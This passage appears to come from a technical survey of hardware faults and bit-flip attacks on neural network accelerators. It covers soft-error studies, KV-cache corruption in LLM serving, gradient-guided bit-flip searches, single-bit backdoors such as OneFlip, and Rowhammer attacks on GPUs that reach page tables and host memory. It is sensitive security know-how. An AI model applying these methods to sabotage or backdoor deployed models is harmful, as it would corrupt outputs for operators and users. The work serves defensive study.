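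Later layers spread the error further. A wrong output becomes a wrong activation in the next layer, and after n more layers with 3 × 3 filters it can affect a square 2n + 1 positions wide in every channel. A wrong value in the middle of a 28 × 28 feature map could reach the whole map after 14 layers.

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) simulated random bit flips in the registers of the arithmetic units while the chip ran AlexNet in 16-bit floating point. On average, 84% of the errors disappeared before the last layer, either because ReLU set the wrong value to zero or because a pooling layer, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, discarded it. About 5.5% of the errors that reached the last layer changed the network's top answer, mostly those that had made a value much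 larger than normal.

### Accidental bit flips in Eyeriss's buffers

Li and colleagues also compared the memories of Eyeriss in a study of soft errors, which are accidental bit flips, often caused by radiation, that leave the circuit undamaged. They matched each line of a software simulator to a part of the chip, then flipped one random bit per run, with 3,000 flips for each type of buffer. The values were 16-bit fixed-point numbers with 10 bits after the binary point. The table gives the percentage of flips that changed the network's top answer.

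| Network | Global buffer | Weight scratchpads | Input scratchpads | Partial-sum scratchpads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 69.70% | 66.37% | 70.90% | 27.98% |
| AlexNet | 0.16% | 3.17% | 0.00% | 0.06% |
| CaffeNet | 0.07% | 2.87% | 0.00% | 0.17% |
| NiN | 0.03% | 4.13% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

For the three larger networks, limited reuse helps explain the low failure rates in the input and partial-sum scratchpads. An error in an input scratchpad affects one row of a feature map, and an error in a partial-sum scratchpad affects only the next addition. Where no failures occurred in 3,000 trials, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, so the zeros do not prove that such errors are harmless.

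Flips in the weight scratchpads were 20 to 140 times as likely to change the answer as flips in the global buffer, probably because they cause larger errors. Reuse does not explain the difference, since in the worked layer an activation in the global buffer goes into up to 1,152 outputs, while a weight in one scratchpad goes into at most 28. In this number format, flipping the highest bit below the sign changes a value by 16. Most trained weights are much smaller than 1, so multiplying a wrong activation by a weight shrinks the error, whereas multiplying a wrong weight by an activation of 10 or 20 enlarges it.

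ConvNet's results are unusual and a poor guide to larger models. The network has only three convolution layers and ten possible answers, and Li and colleagues attribute its high rates to its lack of depth. A rate of almost 70% means that flips in at least 12 of the 16 bit positions sometimes changed the answer, including at least one position worth 1/64 or less. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025), a later review of their own and other groups' work, lists rates between 0.09% and 1.6% for a range of other networks.

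To estimate how often a chip would fail in use, the 2017 study multiplies three numbers:

failures per billion hours = flips per megabit per billion hours × size in megabits × chance that a flip changes the answer

The researchers scaled Eyeriss up to a 16-nanometre chip with a 784 kB (6.1-megabit) global buffer and assumed 20.49 bit flips per megabit per billion hours. With AlexNet, a flip in the global buffer has a 0.0016 probability of causing a failure, so these flips cause 20.49 × 6.1 × 0.0016 = 0.2 failures per billion hours. Flips in the weight scratchpads cause 3.0. With ConvNet, flips in all the buffers together cause about 157. The strictest level of the car safety standard ISO 26262 allows fewer than 10 failures per billion hours for the whole chip, of which the accelerator is only a part.

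Errors in the arithmetic units' registers cause far fewer failures than errors in the buffers. For NiN, the weight scratchpads had a failure rate nearly 1,000 times that of all these registers together. The buffers are larger, and the chip can read a wrong value from a buffer many times but uses a value in an arithmetic register only once.

### Registers in a systolic array

A TPU-style array has no scratchpads, so its registers matter more. In *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024), Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues simulated a weight-stationary array with 8-bit inputs and 32-bit sums. They flipped one random bit in each of 10 million runs and compared eight groups of registers.

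The 32-bit registers, which hold partial sums inside and below the array, made up most of the storage and produced the largest errors on average. But a bit flip in them was fairly unlikely to reach the output, because rounding removes small changes and ReLU removes changes to values that stay negative. Flips in the 8-bit registers after the rounding step were much more likely to reach the output but caused smaller errors. The 8-bit weight and activation registers before the accumulators produced the smallest errors. Activation registers became more sensitive as the array grew, because a wrong activation reaches more columns in a larger array.

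These results probably understate the importance of the weight registers. Each run sent only one set of inputs through the array, so a wrong weight could affect only one output, compared with 756 for the layer in the worked example. The arrays were also small, at most 8 × 8, and the data came from random distributions rather than a real network.

Simulating real networks on larger arrays has since become practical. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) simulates the array's registers in detail only while injecting the fault and runs everything else as ordinary software, which makes it on average 569 times as fast as simulating the whole chip in detail.

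Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Thales*, show how to account for reuse. Common testing tools change a weight in the model itself, which affects every output that depends on it. On a chip that uses a weight four times before replacing it in the register, a flip in that register affects at most four outputs. The researchers calculate the chance that a random flip hits a particular value as follows:

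chance = share of running time spent on the layer × share of registers that hold this type of value × 1 / number of such values in the layer

When the array is fully busy, a layer's share of the running time equals its share of the network's multiplications. Dividing a layer's multiplications by its number of weights gives the number of times the chip uses each weight. The chance of hitting a weight in the array is therefore proportional to how often the chip uses it. For one image, a weight in the worked example's layer is 784 times as likely to be hit as a weight in a fully connected layer, which the chip uses once. A hit in the example layer also affects about 392 outputs on average, compared with one in the fully connected layer.

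In off-chip DRAM, by contrast, all weights take up the same space for the same time, so a random flip is equally likely to hit any of them. Only about 4% of AlexNet's weights are in convolution layers, so a random flip there will usually hit a fully connected layer. Flips in the array are more likely to hit convolution weights than flips in DRAM are.

Tyagi and colleagues checked the formula on a simulated 32 × 32 output-stationary array. For one small layer, they tested a flip of every register bit in every cycle, 2.6 billion flips in all. Across this layer and several real networks, the predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.9998. They also found that accuracy suffers far more than the common tools predict, partly because those tools leave out control registers. These made up 17% of the registers in this array, and an error in one can crash the accelerator.

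### Control logic in a commercial accelerator

Control circuits determine which weights and activations the chip combines, though they store neither. In the example layer, a wrong address in a single matrix instruction on the first TPU could corrupt one tile's contribution to all 100,352 outputs.

Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, tested a commercial design used in wearables, cameras and medical devices. They simulated more than 2 million bit flips for each of three networks. The most vulnerable part was the traversal unit, which controls the order in which data moves to and from the multipliers. The weight decoder, which reads the weights and sends them to the array, was also sensitive.

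A unit's size was a poor predictor of its sensitivity to errors. The unit that adds biases and applies functions such as ReLU is almost as large as the traversal unit but much less sensitive, because those functions mask many errors. The DMA controller is twice as large as the weight decoder but about equally sensitive, because the chip reuses data so much that it seldom needs the controller.

None of the four versions of the Ethos-U55 met the strictest level of the car safety standard, but all four met the two levels below it. The researchers did not test the chip's memories because they assumed that error correction protects them.

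### Permanent faults in a PE

A manufacturing defect or wear can leave a bit permanently stuck at 0 or 1, whatever value the chip tries to store there. In the worked layer, a stuck bit in the weight register at row 109, column 10 affects two weights of output channel 10, the example weight and the one that the PE holds during the first tile's pass. Together they can change every one of the channel's 784 outputs except the one in the top right corner, where both weights multiply a padding zero.

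*FLARE* (2026) explains that a stuck bit does no harm when the weight already has the stuck value in that position. For example, if bit 6 is stuck at 1, small positive weights increase by 64, so 5 becomes 69, but small negative weights such as −5 stay the same.

A fault in the output of the same PE's adder can do more damage because it would affect all three tiles. The third tile does not use this PE's weight register, but its partial sums still pass through the PE on their way down the column. *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2020) confirms that a unit with this kind of fault can add a wrong value even when it has no activations to process.

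The links between PEs can also fail. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) finds that the effect depends on the link's type and position. If the link to the right of this PE failed, the 117 columns beyond it would receive wrong activations during two of the three tiles.

Even a few such faults can be serious, because every layer uses the same PEs. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* reports a simulation of stuck bits in the circuits of a TPU-style chip running a speech recognition network. With four faulty PEs, about 0.005% of the array, accuracy fell from 74.13% to 39.69%. The faults often affected the high bits of a PE's output, which caused large errors in the sums.

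Accuracy depends on which PEs are faulty as well as how many. *HyCA* (2021) tested 50 random arrangements of faults at each fault rate on a 32 × 32 array running ResNet-18. Accuracy varied widely between arrangements with the same fault rate, and some arrangements caused a large loss even when very few PEs were faulty.

The schedule also affects the damage. In *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators* (2019), the chip computes a 64-channel layer on 2 to 64 PEs. A faulty PE affects one channel when there are 64 PEs and two when there are 32, and the average loss of accuracy grows as the number of PEs falls. The loss also depends on which channels the faulty PE computes, so a compiler could reduce it by assigning less important channels to that PE.

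On reprogrammable chips (FPGAs), an ordinary bit flip can act like a permanent fault, because some of the stored bits define the circuit. Ning, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *FTT-NAS*, point out that such errors persist and accumulate until the chip reloads its configuration. They simulated one error per 100,000 multiply-adds. In the worked-example layer, where each output needs 576 multiply-adds, this rate would make about 0.6% of the outputs wrong. In their simulations on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 63.4%, and MobileNet-V2's fell from 92.3% to 10.0%, no better than guessing.

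### Attention caches

In an image network, an activation lasts for one image at most. A language model keeps some of its activations much longer, in the KV cache, which holds the keys and values of earlier tokens. An error there can affect every later token in the same answer.

An error in the stored keys and values can also affect other users. Many requests to a service begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. The widely used serving program vLLM calculates the keys and values for this shared beginning (the prefix) once and uses the same copy for every request that starts with it.

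In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) used software to flip single bits in the cached values of a shared prefix in a GPU's memory. In 2,400 trials with Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, they tested all 16 bits of the bfloat16 format. Flipping the lowest bit changed the answers to 20% of requests on average, and flipping the top exponent bit changed 92%.

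When the researchers sent 100 further requests after each flip, 24,000 in all across two models, the share of changed answers stayed about the same. In a separate test of 120 trials, the error never affected requests with a different prefix. This makes the error harder to notice than a wrong weight, which affects every user of the model.

Most changed answers were still fluent. For 13 of the 16 bits, fewer than 1% of trials produced obvious nonsense. In one answer, the example atom changed from helium to oxygen. However, the study counts any difference in wording as a change, and many of the differences were minor. The model always chose its most likely next token, so without the flip it would have given the same answer every time. Many services add some randomness, which would make small changes harder to detect but also less important.

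Nobody has yet shown that an attacker can physically flip a chosen bit in a shared prefix. vLLM's maintainers rejected a proposed patch because they did not consider the attack plausible in current systems. If accelerators keep shared prefixes in on-chip memory, as the TPU 8i might with its large SRAM, errors there could last much longer than errors in the first TPU's feature maps.

### What random errors reveal about deliberate attacks

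The soft-error experiments roughly show what an attacker could achieve by flipping bits at random. With AlexNet on Eyeriss, one random flip in a weight scratchpad has a 3.17% chance of changing the answer. An attacker who could cause 100 such flips, each during a different inference, would have a 96% chance of changing at least one answer. The same number of flips in the global buffer would give a 15% chance.

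The failure rates per billion hours are much less useful here because they depend on how often radiation flips a bit and on memory size. A larger memory receives more accidental hits. An attacker needs only one vulnerable bit within reach, so a small memory with a low failure rate may still be a good target.

Averages also don't show how much damage the worst bits can do. In their review, Li and colleagues describe BinFI, a tool that searches for critical bits systematically rather than at random. It found 99.56% of them with much less effort than random testing. An attacker who can choose which bit to flip, as the next section discusses, could do far more damage than an average flip would.

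Most of these experiments also leave out main memory, where errors last longest. Li and colleagues did not test it, and Tyagi and colleagues assumed in both their studies that error correction protects DRAM and SRAM. *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance* (2026), a study of networks for spacecraft, makes the same assumption about main memory. The assumption is reasonable for isolated accidental flips, which error correction can repair, but less safe for Rowhammer, which can flip several bits in the same word.

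Single bit flips may not represent even accidental errors well. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, exposed GPUs to a beam of neutrons. One particle could corrupt many outputs, for example by disturbing the circuit that schedules 32 threads at once. The object detector YOLOv3 made critical mistakes 8.66 times as often as simulations with single bit flips predicted. Error correction reduced errors about tenfold but could not prevent errors that began in unprotected circuits. An attacker who disturbs a chip's voltage or clock can also affect many circuits at once, so the beam results may be a better guide to such attacks than simulations of single flips.

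## Which weights and bits an attacker would choose

An 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 93 million weight bits. Flipping 13 well-chosen bits lowers its accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 classes, while flipping 100 bits at random lowers it by less than 1%. These figures come from the 2019 bit-flip attack (BFA), which *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) describes as the same team's earlier work. Much of the later research builds on this attack.

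### Why random flips do little and chosen flips do much

Flipping any of the four lowest bits in an 8-bit weight changes it by at most 8 steps out of a range of 256. Each output is a sum of many products, 576 in the worked layer, so one wrong product seldom matters much. Random errors partly cancel because they push the outputs in different directions, but an attacker can choose flips that are all large and all push towards the same wrong result.

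There are about 6 × 10^93 ways to pick 13 bits out of 93 million, so nobody could try them all. BFA narrows the search with gradients. It measures how wrong the network's answers are on some sample images, a number called the loss, and estimates the effect of each flip:

change in loss ≈ gradient for the weight × change in the weight

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and flipping a high bit changes a weight by a large amount. BFA therefore runs the network with each of the most promising flips in turn and keeps the one that does the most damage. It then repeats the search, because each flip alters the effect of the others.

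BFA's result depends on the sample images. *ZeBRA* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) ran BFA 50 times on each of several networks with different samples. On an 8-bit ResNet-18, BFA needed 5 to 15 flips, with an average of 8. On smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10, 26% of the runs had not reduced accuracy to chance after 50 flips. The search finds a harmful set of bits, but not necessarily the smallest one.

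Random flips are also more harmful when a network keeps many of its values at high precision. Abumandour and colleagues flipped up to 64 random bits across all the parameters of six convolutional networks. Median accuracy hardly changed in five of them, but the sixth, a small speech network called DS-CNN, fell to chance accuracy in 33.4% of runs. DS-CNN keeps almost 10% of its parameter bits in 32-bit tensors, such as biases.

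### Sensitive bits in each number format

The best bit to flip depends on how the chip stores the weight. The floating-point examples below come from *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025).

| Format | Original | Bit flipped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.75 | a high significand bit | 0.875 |
| | 0.75 | sign | −0.75 |
| | 0.75 | lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
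| | 0.75 | highest exponent bit | 2.5 × 10^38 |
| 8-bit integer | 5 | bit 0 | 4 |
| | 5 | bit 6 | 69 |
| | 5 | bit 7 | −123 |
| Position of a sparse weight | k = 365 | bit 8 | k = 109, with the same weight |

In floating point, every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its highest exponent bit. Changing that bit to 1 makes an ordinary weight enormous. Each 32-bit weight has one such bit, so 100 random flips have a 96% chance of hitting at least one. Abumandour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an attacker who did not know where the flips landed still damaged a floating-point VGG16. The experiment found no such dangerous parameters after quantisation to 8 bits.

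In 8-bit integer weights, the top bit is the obvious target, and search attacks almost always flip it. Rakin and colleagues set the scale so that the largest weight in a layer becomes 127. Flipping the top bit of any weight in the layer then changes it by 128 steps, slightly more than that largest weight. One unusually large weight therefore increases the change that a top-bit flip causes in every weight in the layer.

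Storing each weight in a single bit makes the search much harder. According to Abumandour and colleagues, it raised the average number of flips that BFA needed on ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. There is no clear trend between 8 and 4 bits. In tests by Park and colleagues, which counted failed runs as 50 flips, the average fell from 30.3 flips at 8 bits to 16.6 at 4 bits for ResNet-20, but rose from 22.4 to 46.0 for ResNet-56.

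### Position indices in sparse weights

Engineers often prune a network by setting most of its weights to zero, then store only the remaining weights and their positions. In *SparseBFA*, Lee and Chandrakasan attack the positions. Flipping a bit in a position leaves the weight's value unchanged but connects it to the wrong input. In the last row of the table, a weight meant for input channel 40 would multiply values from channel 12 instead.

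| Network and dataset | Accuracy before | Target | Flips, any layer | Flips, without first and last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv4FC2, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | below 11% | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| WRN, CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | below 11% | 1.0 | 12.8 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | below 11% | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 60.2% | below 1% | 3.2 | 11.8 |
| MobileNetV2, TinyImageNet | 43.9% | below 1% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

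Testing every position bit would be slow. If the layer in the worked example kept 5% of its weights, it would have 3,686 weights with about 17 position bits each, so choosing one flip would take nearly 63,000 runs of the network. Lee and Chandrakasan save time by testing only the weights that seem most important.

They also found that sparser networks were more vulnerable, which they attribute to the larger number of possible flips. Their attack assumes that each weight has its own coordinates. In a format that stores the gaps between weights, such as Eyeriss v2's, one flip could move several weights and might do more damage.

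### First, middle and last layers

The sparse-weight results suggest that the first and last layers are the most sensitive. A single flip in the first layer was often enough to reduce a network's accuracy to chance. The study of accidental flips in an image segmentation network, described in the section on biases, also found that weight flips had little effect outside the first layer. A likely reason is that an error in the first layer can spread through every later layer, while an error in the last layer directly affects the output scores, with no ReLU or pooling layer after it to remove the error.

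Results are less consistent for graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite one another. In *Bit-Flip Fault Attack*, Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao (2025) attacked one layer at a time. In a three-layer network called GCN, 204 flips in the second layer reduced accuracy on the Cora dataset from 81% to 24%, while only 22 flips in the third layer reduced it to 21%. But in a five-layer network called GIN, the last layer was the least sensitive. Flipping 409 bits in that layer reduced accuracy from 64% to 60%, while the same number of flips in any of the three middle layers reduced it to 15% or less.

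This is fairly weak evidence about what the best attack could do. The attack picks weights at random within a layer and searches only for the most harmful bit in each. At the lowest flip rates that had an effect, it beat completely random flips by just one percentage point in five of six comparisons.

The type of layer matters as well as its position. Park and colleagues found that one bit flip could reduce MobileNetV2's accuracy on ImageNet to chance. They attribute this to its depthwise layers, where a flip can fill one channel with very large values, and the next layer uses that channel in all of its outputs.

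Protecting only the first and last layers would therefore not be enough. It would make some attacks harder, but the sparse networks in the table still failed after an average of 3 to 13 flips elsewhere.

### Attacks that aim for a particular mistake

BFA makes a network useless, which its operator would probably notice. T-BFA, the targeted version by Rakin and colleagues, uses the same kind of search with a different measure of success. The table gives its average results for an 8-bit ResNet-18 whose accuracy was 69.2% before the attack.

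| Goal | Flips | Success rate | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every image the same answer | 32.6 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Call hens geese, whatever happens to other images | 16.7 | 100% | 32.1% |
| Call hens geese and keep other answers correct | 27.3 | 100% | 59.5% |

Even the last version lowers accuracy by about ten points, so it is only partly hidden. The ImageNet test also covers just one pair of classes, and the success rate was measured on 25 images of hens. On MobileNetV2, which has a fifth as many weights, the same attack needed 45 flips and reduced accuracy from 72% to 34%. Rakin and colleagues explain that a small network has less capacity to meet both aims at once.

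An attacker who targets only one image can be harder to detect. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) treats every bit as an unknown and solves for all of them together. Its attack on an 8-bit ResNet-18 always succeeded, flipping 7.37 bits on average and lowering accuracy on other images by 0.09%.

### Backdoors with a single flip

A backdoor makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a pattern called a trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Earlier methods of adding a backdoor to a running network needed roughly 10 to 100 bit flips. *Deep TROJ* (2024) notes that these methods mostly targeted the last layer.

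OneFlip, the attack by Li, Meng and colleagues, needs to flip only one bit in the last layer of a 32-bit floating-point network. In their example, the flip raises a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. On an ordinary image, the weight's input is about 0.1, so the class score rises by only 0.075. The attacker then designs a trigger that raises the input to 10, so the weight adds 15 to the score, which is enough to determine the network's output.

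OneFlip looks for a bit flip that changes a weight moderately and causes wrong answers only when the trigger is present. Flipping the highest exponent bit, the most destructive one, would make the weight so large that ordinary images would also get wrong answers. On four image datasets, OneFlip succeeded in 99.6% of cases on average and lowered normal accuracy by 0.06%. It requires more access than BFA because someone has to put the trigger into the input.

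Quantised networks are vulnerable too. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) introduces SoleFlip, a backdoor attack that flips a single bit and had an average success rate of 98.9% on these networks.

### How much the attacker has to know

The main objection to these attacks is that most of them need a complete copy of the model. To calculate gradients, an attacker needs the architecture, all the weights and usually some sample data. Lee and colleagues say the attacker also needs to know the storage format.

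Rakin and colleagues reply that attackers can steal this information through side channels. Lee and colleagues are more doubtful. In their review, many attacks based on power use or radiation recover weights accurately only under very restrictive assumptions. Recovering the architecture is easier. The objection is therefore strongest when the model is secret. If a company runs a published model unchanged, the attacker can download the weights and do the whole search elsewhere.

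ZeBRA, by Park and colleagues, doesn't need sample images because it makes synthetic ones. It adjusts random images until they produce the same means and standard deviations inside the network as the training data did. Batch normalisation layers store these statistics, so the attacker can get them from the model. Because the attacker can keep making new images until the search for bits to flip goes well, ZeBRA needed about half as many flips as BFA on CIFAR-10, and none of its runs failed.

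ZeBRA still needs every weight and the batch normalisation statistics. Software often folds these statistics into the weights before deployment, so an attacker who copied only the folded model from an accelerator's memory would not find them. The main experiments also used real images to decide when the attack had succeeded. With synthetic images for that step too, the attack sometimes stopped early, leaving ResNet-50 with an average accuracy of 12.3% on ImageNet.

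The graph network attack needs more information than it appears to. Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao assume that the attacker has no knowledge of the model but has access to its gradients. Calculating gradients normally requires the weights, so this assumption leaves out much of the attack's difficulty.

### An attack without the weights

CoarseHammer, which Abumandour and colleagues published in November 2026, is a stronger answer to the objection. It can use a flip in any bit of a quantised model's small high-precision tensors (see the section on biases). In the six convolutional networks, the squared change in the final scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large after a random flip in a typical bias tensor as after one in a typical 8-bit tensor. The attacker can therefore choose a tensor by its size and format.

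| Attack | Needs the weights | Needs real sample data | Needs exact bits | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFA | yes | yes | yes | disables the network |
| T-BFA | yes | yes | yes | causes chosen mistakes |
| ZeBRA | yes | no | yes | disables the network |
| OneFlip | yes | a few images | yes, one | adds a backdoor |
| CoarseHammer | no | no | no | disables the network |

CoarseHammer still requires the attacker to know the architecture and run a program on the same machine as the model. The target tensors must also be in DRAM that is vulnerable to Rowhammer despite its built-in protection. The attack is less precise than the others because the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives.

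Abumandour and colleagues tested the attack on a desktop computer with up-to-date software. In the median attack, which used 16 vulnerable memory pages, all four language models fell from between 56% and 63% to 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options. ResNet-50 fell from 96.1% to 21.6% on CIFAR-10.

Further training didn't reliably stop the attack. The researchers trained the six convolutional networks for 50 more rounds while flipping up to four bits per round. The training changed up to 40% of the 8-bit weights, which would make a list of bits chosen beforehand out of date. Four of the networks still fell to chance accuracy in every run. Training repaired some of the damage in the other two, so ResNet-18 fell to chance in 92% of runs and ResNet-50 in 44%.

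### Reaching the chosen bit

An attacker can use a harmful bit flip only if the hardware allows it. With Rowhammer, most DRAM cells do not flip, and those that do usually flip in only one direction. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reports 22,918 cells that could flip on two test machines. About half changed only from 0 to 1 and the rest only from 1 to 0.

This makes the number of required flips very important. Abumandour and colleagues estimate the chance of finding suitable cells for r exact bits as

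chance = (1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r

where m is the number of memory pages that the attacker has examined and p is the chance that a given cell can flip. One gibibyte has 262,144 pages. In tests of 40 memory modules, the median module had 33 flippable bits per million. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.98% chance for one exact bit but only about 0.008% for 13. With 0.01 flippable bits per million, the chance for even one exact bit is 0.26%, while CoarseHammer, which accepts many different bits, has at least a 94.8% chance of landing a flip.

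Real attackers can improve these odds by looking for harmful bits among the cells that can flip. Rakin and colleagues search for another bit if the hardware cannot flip their first choice. On a computer with an Intel processor and DDR3 memory, two flips made a ResNet-20 give the same answer for 89% of images. In their simulations, where they could flip any bit, the figure reached 100% after an average of about five flips.

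The attacker also has to know where the bit is in memory. In the experiment by Rakin and colleagues, the weights were in memory in the same order as in the model file, so the attacker could find the right page from a weight's position in the file. An accelerator's software may reorder the weights, as NVDLA's does, and an attacker who hit the wrong weight as a result would do little more damage than a random flip.

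CoarseHammer needs a less exact map because it can use any bit in a target tensor, but it depends on the accelerator keeping those tensors in DRAM. Abumandour and colleagues did not test accelerators that hold them in on-chip memory. Gemmini's scale factors, for example, are part of its instructions.

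## Attacks on off-chip memory and the memory bus

Attackers usually target off-chip DRAM because it holds the whole model while the model is loaded and lies outside the accelerator die. An error there lasts until the model is reloaded, while one in the array is gone within microseconds. Attackers also have more ways to reach DRAM than to reach the other memories. Software can disturb it, a probe can tap the wires that lead to it, and some of its contents survive a restart.

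### How Rowhammer flips a bit

DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and the capacitors are arranged in rows. To read a value, the chip must activate the whole row containing it, and each activation drains a little charge from nearby rows. Charge also leaks away by itself, so the memory refreshes every row at regular intervals to restore its charge. A Rowhammer attack succeeds if a program activates a row so often that a bit in a neighbouring row changes before the next refresh.

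The number of activations this takes has fallen as cells have shrunk. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites minimums of about 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4. The GDDR6 graphics memory it tested needed about 12,300 activations within a 23-millisecond refresh period.

The attacker's program only has to read its own memory, so ordinary access controls don't stop it. But several obstacles make it hard to flip the specific bit the attacker wants to change.

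Manufacturing determines which cells can flip and in which direction. GPUHammer found eight such cells in four banks (independent sections of the memory), six that flipped from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. If that memory held 8-bit integer weights, only one of the eight cells would line up with a weight's top bit. That cell flips only from 1 to 0, so it could change only negative weights, whose top bit is 1. Three cells would line up with bit 6, where a flip changes a weight by 64, and three with bit 0, where a flip changes it by only 1.

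The victim's data must also lie on a flippable cell. An attacker can look for such cells in its own memory, release the block that contains one, and try to get the system to give that block to the victim. In the GPUHammer experiment, the victim's software placed data in steps of 256 bytes, or 2,048 bits, so a flippable cell had to be at one specific position out of 2,048 to match a particular bit of the model. At 16 flippable cells per gigabyte, the card's 48 GB would contain about 770, and the expected number of matches for that bit would be 0.4.

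Finally, the memory has its own defences. Many DRAM chips detect rows that a program activates unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. These circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and all the GPU attacks described below evade them. Error-correcting code (ECC), where enabled, corrects single bit flips.

### From processor memory to graphics cards

*DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) combined Rowhammer with a search for the weight bits that would harm accuracy if flipped. On an ordinary computer running quantised networks from main memory, an unprivileged program flipped a series of these bits and reduced the networks' accuracy to nearly that of guessing within minutes.

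GPUHammer was the first such attack on a separate graphics card, the Nvidia RTX A6000, which is common in workstations and available in the cloud. The attacker and the victim took turns using the same card, with ECC off. Lin and colleagues attacked five image networks with 16-bit floating-point weights. Two of the flippable cells lined up with the top exponent bit, where a flip from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536. One such flip reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.26% to 0.02%. Flips in two other cells, which lined up with the significand, had almost no effect. None of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

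Each attempt in this experiment moved the model a random distance in memory, so the bit flip hit a different weight that the attacker had not chosen. The published figures are the largest accuracy loss from 50 attempts, which took about half an hour per model. With one of the memory cells, the networks lost more than 99% of their accuracy on average after only eight attempts. For floating-point models, the position of the flipped bit within a weight matters much more than which weight is hit.

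Eight bit flips on one card didn't show how common the problem was. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards. Sixteen of the 17 RTX A6000s had flips, but none of the eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards did. The vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte. On one card, their method found 379 flips in the same four banks where the GPUHammer method found 11.

About 92% of those 379 flips went from 0 to 1. This direction helps an attacker of floating-point models, because the top exponent bit of an ordinary weight is 0. In a model with 8-bit integer weights, a cell that flips from 0 to 1 and stores a weight's top bit can change that weight only if the weight is zero or positive.

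In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues extended the attack to the RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card. They found 1,171 bit flips on it and 202 on an RTX A6000, according to the Tom's Hardware article *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

### Page tables and compiled code

GDDRHammer and GeForge attacked page tables rather than weights. Page tables record where a program's data is in physical memory. A program on a GPU uses virtual addresses, and the hardware looks up each one in these tables, which are also in the GPU's memory.

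A bit flip can change the address in one of the attacker's own page-table entries. If the new address happens to hold another page table, the attacker can edit that table like ordinary data and so reach any part of the GPU's memory. Each entry also has a field that selects either GPU memory or the host computer's memory, so the attacker may be able to reach the host's memory too.

A bit flip is usable only if it changes the right part of a page-table entry. Hu and colleagues could use 9.2% of the flips they found. Once they had picked one, the attack took an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials to gain access to the host's memory. GeForge targets the page directory, which is one level higher and has entries that point to whole page tables.

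A page table is often a better target than any weight. An attacker who controls one can write any value to any weight or copy the entire model, while an attacker who flips weight bits directly is limited to the flips that the chip allows. ECC should not detect changes made through the page table, since the memory would store them as normal writes with valid check bits. The attacker also doesn't need to search for a small set of harmful bits, which much of the research on weights is devoted to.

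GDDRHammer and GeForge can reach the host only if the IOMMU, which restricts attached devices' access to host memory, is off. It is off by default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) got past an active IOMMU and gained full administrator control by corrupting data that the GPU is allowed to change and that Nvidia's driver on the host trusts. Rowhammer is therefore a danger even on a single-user machine if the user runs an untrusted GPU program.

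GPUBreach also attacked compiled code. To run a model, a GPU needs the instructions in its memory as well as the weights. Many models use cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines. Lin and colleagues changed a single branch instruction in the copy of cuBLAS in GPU memory, and the accuracy of image networks fell from as much as 80% to 0%. The weights were unchanged, so a checksum over them would not have detected the attack. One altered routine can also affect every model that calls it.

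The nearest equivalent on the first TPU is the compiled program in host memory, which an attack on the host's DRAM could in principle alter.

### Rowhammer with error correction on

Nvidia recommended ECC as the main defence against these attacks, and it was enough to stop the early ones. Many cards run without it, because on an RTX A6000 it takes up about 6% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered cards of this type with ECC off by default.

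*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then presented a much stronger hammering method. The table uses that paper's comparison of the GPU attacks, with ECC off.

| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
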